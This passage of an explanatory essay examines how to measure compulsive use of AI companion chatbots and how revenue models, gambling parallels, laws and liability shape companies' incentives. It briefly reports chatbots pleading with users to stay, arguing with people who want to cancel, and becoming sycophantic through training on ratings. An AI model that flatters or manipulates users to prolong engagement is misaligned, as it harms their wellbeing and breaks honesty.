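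Use after a break is stronger evidence of created demand, because it shows whether exposure raised later demand. But habits are common and often harmless. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial was small and doesn't rule out compulsion in a few people, but it shows why researchers need to compare companions with an ordinary pastime. If a companion is no more habit-forming than a word game, the habit alone is little cause for concern.

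Failed attempts to cut down are direct evidence of compulsive demand. Researchers could ask people each month whether they had tried to use the chatbot less and whether they had succeeded, then compare the answers with usage records. They could also track how many people choose to set limits on their own use, which has provided behavioral evidence for social media. The default limits in Adam's Law can't provide the same evidence, because a teenager who gets around a limit that her parents left in place may never have wanted to stop.

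Data on sleep, time with people and spending show whether the use does harm. By themselves they don't show compulsion, since someone may willingly give up an hour of sleep for a conversation. But if people who fail to cut down also sleep less, see fewer friends or spend more than they can afford, the case for compulsive demand is much stronger. Bank records could show subscription payments, just as they showed deposits to sportsbooks, but they would miss everyone who uses a free version.

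A doctor's diagnosis would in principle be the strongest evidence, because the doctor would have checked for both harm and loss of control. But compulsive use of AI has no diagnostic code. A patient who can't stop talking to a chatbot may appear in medical records only as anxious or short of sleep, so researchers can't find such cases by searching the records. If psychiatrists created a code, diagnoses would rise from zero as doctors learned to use it, even if the number of patients stayed the same. Researchers could then learn about created demand only by comparing diagnosis rates between places or groups with different access to AI products.

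Helpline calls would have the same awareness problem here as they do for gambling. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, according to ZwillGen. These counts concern suicide and self-harm, and a person can be at risk of either without using a chatbot compulsively. The counts will also rise when a company gains users or improves its detection software.

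### How many people the study needs

Compulsive use is probably rare, so the study has to be large. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people required in each of two groups:

n per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who have the problem without the product, and d is the rise that researchers want to detect. The number 16 is a rounded value that gives the study an 80 percent chance of finding a rise of that size, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If 2 percent of people have a problem and the product adds 0.3 percentage points, the study needs

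16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.003² = 34,844

or about 35,000 people in each group. A survey of 6,000 people per wave, about the size of the second Massachusetts casino survey, can reliably detect only a rise of about 0.7 points. A true rise of 0.5 points would come out as statistically significant only about half the time. If a survey of that size finds no change, a rise of 0.3 points, which would be 300 people in every 100,000, remains quite possible.

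Difference-in-differences can require a larger sample because it compares four averages instead of two, and each has its own sampling error. If researchers survey different people before and after, the required sample doubles to about 70,000 in each group each time. If they survey the same people both times and the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 35,000 per group is still enough.

But many people don't answer a second time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year, and only 439 of the original 1,182 took part again. At that rate, a study would have to recruit around 94,000 people per group to finish with 35,000. Dropout can also distort the result. Of the 439, 108 (25 percent) had stopped using chatbots, but the share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 9 to 72 percent, depending on how many of the other 743 had stopped. The paper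 uses a statistical model of who drops out to correct for this, but the model's assumptions may be wrong about the people who are missing.

Comparing states raises the requirement again, because people in the same state share the same schools, news and economy. Suppose the share of people with a problem changes by a typical 0.4 points from state to state, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Interviewing more people in a state measures that change more precisely but doesn't remove it. Only adding states averages it out. With k states in each group and unlimited interviews, the smallest rise that a study could reliably detect is about

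2.8 × √(2/k) × 0.4

With 12 states in each group, the smallest rise the study could reliably detect is 0.46 points. Detecting a rise of 0.3 points would take 28 states in each group, or 56 in total, and there are only 50. If the unrelated changes were typically 0.2 points instead, seven states per group would be enough. Researchers should use earlier surveys to estimate the typical size of these changes before they spend money on interviews. Treating 70,000 people in 24 states as independent cases would make an uncertain result look precise.

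A study needs far fewer participants if it includes only people who already use companions. If a tenth of adults use them, a rise of 0.3 points among all adults means a rise of 3 points among users, provided that nobody else is affected. Detecting an increase from 2 to 5 percent would take only about 600 users per group, with the midpoint of 3.5 percent as p. Studies of laws that restrict a product have this practical advantage because researchers can find its users before the law takes effect.

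A company's holdout group avoids the problem of too few states, because the company assigns individual users, not states, to groups. It can also be large enough to study severe cases. Detecting an increase in heightened attachment from 0.15 to 0.20 percent would take about 96,000 people per group. Academic surveys are unlikely to reach that many people, but a company with 800 million weekly users would need only about one user in 8,000 for each group.

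### Questionnaires that miss dependent users

These calculations assume that researchers can tell who has a problem, and the existing questionnaires may not be good enough for that. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, yet this group's overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their typical answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent on chatbots was strong disagreement.

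This may be partly because researchers adapted many of these scales from work on addiction and emotional relationships. The young adults instead mostly described asking a chatbot before thinking for themselves, relying on it to pass a class, or being unable to make a decision without it. Only five of those who called themselves dependent used chatbots for company. A scale that measures longing for a chatbot would miss a student who can no longer start an essay alone.

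A person who has never tried to use a chatbot less may say she depends on it the way she depends on her car, so self-described dependence is not the same as compulsive demand. The scales might still be right, but the survey didn't include the clinical interviews that could have shown which participants had lost control.

Errors in a questionnaire greatly increase the number of people a study needs. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 60 percent of compulsive users and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. When the true rate rises from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, the measured rate rises only from about 4.14 to 4.31 percent. That is little more than half the true rise, and the false positives add noise, so by the same formula the study would need about 217,000 people per group instead of 35,000.

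A short set of questions about behavior would probably work better than a long scale about feelings. Did you decide to use the chatbot less in the past month? Did you manage it? Has using it caused you a problem, and did you carry on anyway? Clinicians could interview a few hundred of the respondents to find out how often the answers are wrong. The researchers should keep the wording the same in every wave, since new wording can change the answers even when behavior hasn't changed.

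### Who holds the data

The companies have the records that would answer most of these questions, but they publish mainly totals. Anyone can download and reuse the data in Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, if they credit the source. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses this data to show that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. Created demand would produce this pattern, but so would people gradually discovering how useful the product was. The data are aggregated, so researchers can't link a person's use to their sleep or attempts to cut down.

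Outsiders also can't check what a company leaves out. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Some numbers become public only through leaks. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that an OpenAI employee gave the New York Times an internal document that puts requests for life advice at about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations.

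Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven sets of conversations users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users, about five each. The data is useful for learning what people talk about, but five conversations per user are far too few to follow a habit over months.

Data on companion apps are even scarcer. Hwang and colleagues say there are few studies because researchers have limited access to data from the popular apps. Researchers can ask users to share their own records, but only about a fifth of the people in the Character.AI survey shared their chats. People with the most private or troubling conversations may be the least willing to do so.

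The new laws will produce more information without giving much of it to researchers. Under Adam's Law, independent auditors will examine whether companies protect children, but their reports to the state's attorney general will stay confidential. From 2028, the attorney general will publish only a yearly summary, according to GovBuddy. New York's second law may make research harder. It requires companies to delete the data they used to check a person's age, as LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. This protects users' privacy, but researchers could not later find out how many 17-year-olds had passed as adults.

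For now, the trial described above could happen only with a company's consent. OpenAI's joint trial with MIT shows that such cooperation is possible. Researchers would need records for individuals, which they could analyze on the company's own secure computers, and participants' permission to link those records to surveys. They would also need a contract that let them publish whatever they found, and they would have to register the outcomes they planned to measure before seeing any results.

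## What created demand would mean for AI companies' incentives

How a company earns its money partly determines whether it would welcome a trial that might find compulsive use among its customers. An app with a flat monthly fee can lose money on a user who talks to it all night, while an app that shows ads or sells messages earns more the longer the user stays.

### What one more hour is worth

A company's gain from one more hour of use is roughly

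gain = r × V + m − s

Here r is the rise in the chance the user stays another month, V is the company's profit from him that month if he does, m is the money the hour brings in directly, and s is the cost of running the chatbot for an hour. Under a flat subscription, m is zero. Under advertising, m is the ad revenue from the hour, and under pay-as-you-go or in-app purchases, it is what the user spends during the hour.

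All the figures in the following example are invented. Running the chatbot costs 10 cents an hour. One company charges $20 a month, a second earns 15 cents an hour from ads, and a third charges 50 cents an hour. An ordinary user chats for 20 hours a month, and one more hour makes him 1 percentage point more likely to stay. The subscription company makes $18 a month from him, the ad-funded company $1 and the pay-as-you-go company $8, so their gains from another hour are:

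Subscription: 0.01 × 18 + 0 − 0.10 = $0.08

Advertising: 0.01 × 1 + 0.15 − 0.10 = $0.06

Pay-as-you-go: 0.01 × 8 + 0.50 − 0.10 = $0.48

A compulsive user who chats for 150 hours a month is already almost certain to stay, so another hour raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points.

| How the company earns | Monthly profit, ordinary user | Monthly profit, compulsive user | One more hour, ordinary user | One more hour, compulsive user |
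|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $18.00 | $5.00 | +8 cents | −9.5 cents |
| Advertising | $1.00 | $7.50 | +6 cents | +5.8 cents |
| Pay-as-you-go | $8.00 | $60.00 | +48 cents | +46 cents |

The subscription company wants people to use the chatbot enough to renew, but after that each additional hour only adds to its costs. It loses money on a user who spends more than 200 hours a month on the chatbot. The other two companies make more than seven times as much from the compulsive user as from the ordinary one.

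A subscription company can still profit from compulsive demand, because some compulsive users don't chat for long hours. Suppose a woman chats for 20 hours a month and wants to cancel but keeps failing to. If each monthly renewal is worth $18 to the company, and her compulsion raises the chance that she renews from 60 to 90 percent, the compulsion is worth an average of 0.3 × $18 = $5.40 a month.

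Subscription companies lose money on very heavy use because of the cost of running the chatbot, and that cost is falling. Character.AI halved its cost per token (a word or piece of a word) in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. If the cost in the example halved to 5 cents an hour, the subscription company's monthly profit from the compulsive user would rise from $5 to $12.50, and the ad-funded company's margin on each hour would double.

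Conversations can also have value as training data. Browning (2026) argues in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that companion developers prolong chats partly to collect material to improve their models. If an hour of chat were worth more than 9.5 cents as data, even the subscription company would gain from the compulsive user's extra hour. But the 150th hour with the same person probably improves a model much less than the first.

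### How AI companies earn

Companion apps often combine these sources of revenue. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, sells subscriptions and in-app tokens and earns money from online marketing, according to its Hong Kong listing document. Its consumer products averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.8 million paying users, or roughly 6 percent. These figures also cover products such as its video generator, so they don't show how many Talkie users pay. Pandit and colleagues audited five other companion apps and found that all five acknowledge tracking users and using the data for advertising.

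Character.AI had enormous use and little revenue. Its basic chat was free, and it earned most of its money from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the service had about 20 million monthly users and $30 million a year in recurring revenue, or $1.50 per user per year. The service also handled over a billion queries a day, so it earned only about 8 cents per thousand queries. A company in that position has a strong reason to add ads or in-app purchases, which bring in more money from heavy use.

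Companies that make general assistants earn much of their money from businesses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $100,000 each, or at least $1.19 billion in total. Anthropic also told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, so customers would have to run 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount from them. Business customers pay to get work done, and their finance departments have good reason to question hours of chatting that produce nothing.

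This difference gives the makers of general assistants less reason to encourage compulsive use, but it doesn't remove the risk. These companies also sell to consumers, and most people with an AI companion use a general-purpose chatbot. A company could earn most of its money from businesses while a small group of consumers became attached to the same model.

### What companies promise and what they count

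Anthropic's legal structure gives its directors some room to turn down profitable use that harms people. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. However, these rules don't set a limit on use or define how much harm is too much.

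A target for more daily users, like OpenAI's, rewards return visits more than long sessions. The woman who decides every morning to stay away from ChatGPT and opens it every night would count the same as someone who returns each day for help with a job application. The counts of monthly and paying users in MiniMax's listing document have the same limitation, since both include people who want to stop.

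Companies can also offer tools for limiting use, but few people may choose them. British gambling sites must offer some of these tools. Forrest and McHale (2022), in *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*, analyzed records of 139,152 accounts at seven online gambling companies for the year to June 2019. On about 0.9 percent of accounts, customers set, changed or canceled an optional reminder of how long they had been playing. Customers set deposit limits on at least 21.5 percent of accounts, but many of these limits were too high to make much difference.

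Most participants in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues kept limits that affected their use, but the researchers had guided them through setting those limits, whereas gamblers had to find the reminder themselves. An AI company that puts a break reminder deep in a settings menu can therefore claim to offer a safeguard while losing almost no use. It would lose more if it asked every new user to choose a limit.

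### How much gambling revenue comes from people who want to stop

Gambling companies charge by the bet and, as one would expect, their revenue depends heavily on a few customers. When Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by the total amount bet, the top 1 percent supplied 37.4 percent of the companies' revenue, and the top 10 percent supplied 79.0 percent. The average account lost £275 over the year, which implies that losses in the top 1 percent averaged about £10,000.

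Spending is similarly concentrated in other countries. In *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players from Germany, Spain, Netherlands*, Auer and Griffiths compared 926,086 online gamblers in six countries in 2026. The top fifth of spenders wagered 95 percent of the total in the United States and 79 percent in the Netherlands.

Concentration alone doesn't show compulsion, since a rich customer can lose £10,000 and be content. Research that Forrest and McHale cite found that only 7 to 12 percent of people who gambled above recommended limits had experienced harm. A study for the state of Connecticut came closer to measuring compulsion. It found that 1.8 percent of residents had a gambling problem and that about half of the state's online sports betting revenue came from them, as New England Public Media (2024) reports. On average, they lost about 55 times as much on these bets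 as other residents, most of whom don't bet on sports at all. Together with people at risk of a problem, they made up just under 7 percent of residents and supplied nearly 71 percent of all legal gambling revenue, according to CT Mirror.

Account records contain no diagnoses, so an estimate like Connecticut's must depend partly on what people say about their own gambling. The records do show who has tried to stop. In the British data, 2.3 percent of account holders barred themselves from a company's site for at least six months. They lost an average of £931 during the year, so their share of revenue was

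0.023 × 931 / 275 = 7.8 percent

The 2.5 percent of account holders who took shorter breaks supplied 7.9 percent of revenue. Some people were probably in both groups, so together the groups supplied between 8 and 16 percent of revenue.

This is far less than half, but the British figure probably misses many compulsive gamblers. Most people with a gambling problem may never bar themselves, and those who bar themselves lose no more money at that company for the rest of the year. But some people close an account only because the company has annoyed them. The two estimates also cover different countries and kinds of gambling. They suggest that companies earn at least about a tenth of their revenue from people who have trouble stopping, and possibly much more.

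With that much money at stake, a company has little reason to look hard for customers in trouble. Of the British customers who lost more than £2,000 in the year, 64.5 percent received no message about safer gambling, and fewer than 1 percent received a phone call. Forrest and McHale think most of these customers were probably gambling safely, but an email costs almost nothing, so the companies could have contacted them all.

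### Why companion apps' revenue is harder to read

No comparable figures seem to exist for companion apps. The closest is in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*, which reports data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that the top 10 percent of companion apps earned 89 percent of the category's revenue. This figure compares apps, so it doesn't show whether spending is concentrated among a few customers, as it is in the British gambling data, where the top 20 percent of accounts supplied 89.2 percent of revenue. A few apps could dominate the market even if every customer spent the same amount.

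Even a figure for individual users could be misleading, because most people use these apps for free. If all of Character.AI's estimated $30 million in revenue came from people paying $9.99 a month, it had about 250,000 subscribers, or 1.25 percent of its users. Revenue would then be more concentrated than in any of the gambling data, yet nobody could spend more than $120 a year, and the subscribers might all be happy with what they bought.

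A better measure would be the share of revenue that comes from people who have tried to cut down and failed. Apps that sell tokens are the most likely to resemble gambling, since a user can keep buying more. For subscription apps, the relevant group is people who want to cancel but don't.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that the UK's AI Security Institute ask makers of general-purpose models what percentage of use is parasocial, meaning that people treat the chatbot as a social partner. The answers would help show how common companionship is on general assistants, but not how much a company earns from it, because companion users could be a tiny share of its users and all buy its most expensive plan.

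### What restraint costs when rivals are less restrained

States that ban sports betting face a version of this problem. Goss and Mangrum simulated legalization in each of the 20 states without legal online betting in early 2025. Missouri, which has since legalized it, was near one extreme because its two largest cities lie on the borders of legal states. Its residents were already depositing about $348 million a year with sportsbooks, mostly by crossing those borders, and Missouri collected no tax on it.

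In the simulation, legalization raises Missouri's deposits to $1.88 billion a year, and a 10 percent tax brings in $188 million. It also adds about 4,400 seriously overdue car loans and credit cards. Missouri collects nearly$43,000 of tax for each of these, compared with about $11,000 in California, where most people live far from a legal state. Missouri's figure is higher because its ban wasn't preventing all the harm. Goss and Mangrum argue that this could lead a state to legalize even if betting costs society more than it raises in tax.

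The evidence for lost revenue is stronger than the evidence for harm across the border. The simulation relies on border estimates for delinquency that are uncertain and imply impossibly large effects on young bettors. The tax figure is probably too high as well, because it applies the tax rate to deposits, while most states tax only what sportsbooks keep. The ban still had a large effect even in Missouri, where it held deposits to less than a fifth of the simulated level.

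When Missourians gamble in Kansas, Missouri loses revenue and has to deal with the debts they bring home. A restrained AI company also loses revenue when a user leaves for a more manipulative rival, but it doesn't bear any of the harm that follows. It may even be better off if he was a subscriber whose heavy use made him unprofitable.

The pressure is stronger when manipulative design attracts profitable users. Suppose two companion apps each decide whether to use hooks, such as a chatbot that pleads with people to stay. In this invented example, the first company's monthly profits are:

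| | Rival is restrained | Rival uses hooks |
|---|---|---|
| First company is restrained | $10 million | $6 million |
| First company uses hooks | $12 million | $8 million |

Whatever the rival does, the first company earns $2 million more by using hooks. The rival faces the same choice, so both use them and earn $8 million each. They would earn $10 million each if neither did. In this example, the hooks mostly move users from one app to the other and add to both companies' costs, so a law banning them would raise both companies' profits.

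Suppose instead that hooks create demand, drawing in enough new hours of paid use that each company earns $11 million a month when both use them. A ban would then cost each company $1 million a month, and both would lobby against it. Whether hooks create demand or only displace it therefore affects which laws the industry is likely to support.

A company might also argue, as Missouri could, that its users would get hooked elsewhere anyway. That is true only if they would switch to an alternative. Most of the money spent on Norway's slot machines did not move to other recorded gambling after Norway removed them. Switching chatbots is easier, since many users of companion chatbots already have more than one, but some people who lost GPT-4o found no substitute.

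A voluntary agreement among companion app companies would be hard to maintain. Pandit and colleagues cite one count in which the number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to at least 337 by July 2025. Any company could gain users by breaking the agreement. Laws can cover all the companies in a state, though not necessarily those abroad.

### Limits on hours and features

Legal limits on use affect some businesses much more than others. Suppose the compulsive user in the first example is 16 and lives in California, where Adam's Law will by default limit him to two hours a day. The limit would cut his use from 150 hours a month, or five hours a day, to 60 hours a month.

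| How the company earns | Monthly profit before the limit | Monthly profit after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $5.00 | $14.00 |
| Advertising | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| Pay-as-you-go | $60.00 | $24.00 |

If he keeps subscribing, the subscription company gains from the law. The companies that lose have the strongest reason to keep him chatting, and so to make their age checks easy to pass.

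Bans on features that keep people coming back, like those in New York's second law, reduce r, the effect of an extra hour on the chance that a user stays. If a ban halved r for the ordinary user, the subscription company would lose 1 cent from another hour instead of gaining 8 cents. Such a ban could therefore remove the company's reason to prolong conversations, even where the law sets no limit on hours.

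A teenager can get around California's limit by switching apps. Germany addresses this problem in gambling with a deposit limit of €1,000 a month that normally applies to all licensed sites combined, and a government database checks each deposit, as Auer and Griffiths explain. German players bet and lost the least of the six nationalities studied, but the limit may not be the reason, because the countries also differ in which games they allow and what their residents like. A similar database for chatbots would have to record how long each person spent confiding in them, and many people would find that worse than the problem it solved.

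Mandatory limits on adults could also be criticized as paternalistic, because they would take away something that contented heavy users value. Adam's Law avoids part of this objection by covering only minors and letting parents change the settings.

For adults, a better approach would be to require companies to ask each new user to choose a limit, with "none" as an option. Britain now has a similar rule for gambling sites, which must prompt new customers to set a deposit limit. Requiring this choice would help people who know they have a problem with self-control, but it would do little for those who don't expect one.

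### Making companies pay for harm

Liability adds an expected cost to each hour of use, equal to the chance that the hour leads to a payout multiplied by the size of the payout. In the first example, the ad-funded company gains 5.8 cents from each extra hour of compulsive use. If a typical payout were $5 million, one payout for every 87 million of those hours would cancel the gain. If each compulsive user spends 150 hours a month on the product, that is one payout a year for about every 48,000 compulsive users. Even rare lawsuits could therefore matter to a company that earns little from each user.

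The leading cases so far concern deaths. Browning recounts that in January 2026, Google and Character.AI settled a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The same companies faced similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado. Another suit, against OpenAI and Microsoft, concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder and suicide in Connecticut.

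The Florida case ended in a settlement, which doesn't decide whether the chatbot's design was defective, so other companies are still unsure what they must change. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, asks whether courts should treat chatbots as products, which would make the companies behind them liable for design flaws and missing warnings.

Lawsuits over deaths give companies a stronger reason to detect suicidal users than to reduce compulsive use. Someone who has lost sleep and friends over two years of compulsive chatbot use may have a much smaller claim, and would have to show what his life would have been like without the product, which is difficult even for researchers with data on thousands of people.

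Fines don't require each user to prove harm, but they can come late and address problems other than engagement-driven design. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in May 2025, more than two years after its order against the company. The violations included unclear privacy notices and a lack of age checks. A company could correct both without changing the features that keep people using its product.

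Heavier penalties would be a stronger deterrent, but they could deprive people of a product that helps them. Suppose an app has 1,000 heavy users, of whom 100 are compulsive and 900 are content. If the company can't tell them apart and fears lawsuits, its safest choice is to cut off all 1,000. Nine content users would then lose something they value for each compulsive user who might benefit. Some of the 900 could be isolated older adults, who may gain the most from a companion. Courts could reduce this risk by basing liability on specific practices, such as pleading with users who say they want to leave, instead of on heavy use itself.

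### Rewarding use that people are later glad of

Reporting rules would change incentives less directly. If companies had to publish how many users had tried and failed to cut down, parents, investors and business customers could take that into account. But a company that surveyed its users carefully would find more problems than one that asked a vague question, so the rule could put the more honest company at a disadvantage. Connecticut avoided this by paying outside researchers to study its whole gambling market. A state could do the same for chatbots and ask what share of each company's revenue comes from compulsive users.

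A company could also change what it tries to maximize. It could ask a sample of users a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time, then count only the hours they endorse. With invented figures for two versions of a chatbot:

| | Frank version | Clingy version |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hours per user | 20 | 24 |
| Share of hours later endorsed | 85% | 65% |
| Endorsed hours | 17.0 | 15.6 |
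| Regretted hours | 3.0 | 8.4 |

A company would choose the clingy version if it maximized total hours of use, and the frank version if it maximized only the hours users endorse as worthwhile. Maximizing endorsed hours is less paternalistic than setting a time limit, because users decide which hours count.

The target is still easy to game. A third version that kept people chatting for 40 hours, half of which they regretted, would score 20 endorsed hours and beat both of the others. Subtracting the regretted hours from the endorsed ones solves that problem. The frank version then scores 14, the clingy one 7.2 and the third 0.

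Flattery is a harder problem, because a company that trains its chatbot on these answers may teach it to make people feel good about time they would otherwise regret. Training on thumbs-up ratings seems to have made GPT-4o more sycophantic in a similar way. The company would do better to keep the answers out of training and use them only to choose between finished versions of the chatbot. Outside researchers should also survey people who have quit, since a survey of current users leaves out many of those with regrets.

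Galbraith's argument applies to endorsement too, because a product that can change what people want can also change what they are glad to have done. Hayek would reply that a reader who has learned to love Austen is still a good judge of her own reading. One way to check is to ask people again after two weeks without the chatbot, when its immediate pull has faded. If they still think the time was well spent, that is better evidence than the same answer given during a conversation.

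Companies would adopt such a target voluntarily only if it were profitable, which depends on whether people who regret their use leave. If they do, endorsed hours predict renewals, and a subscription company has good reason to care about them. But endorsed hours don't predict renewal for the woman who wants to cancel and can't, and the company earns $5.40 a month more from her than it would if she could act on her decision. A law that let people cancel in one step and barred the chatbot from arguing with them would reduce that profit without restricting anyone who wanted to stay.
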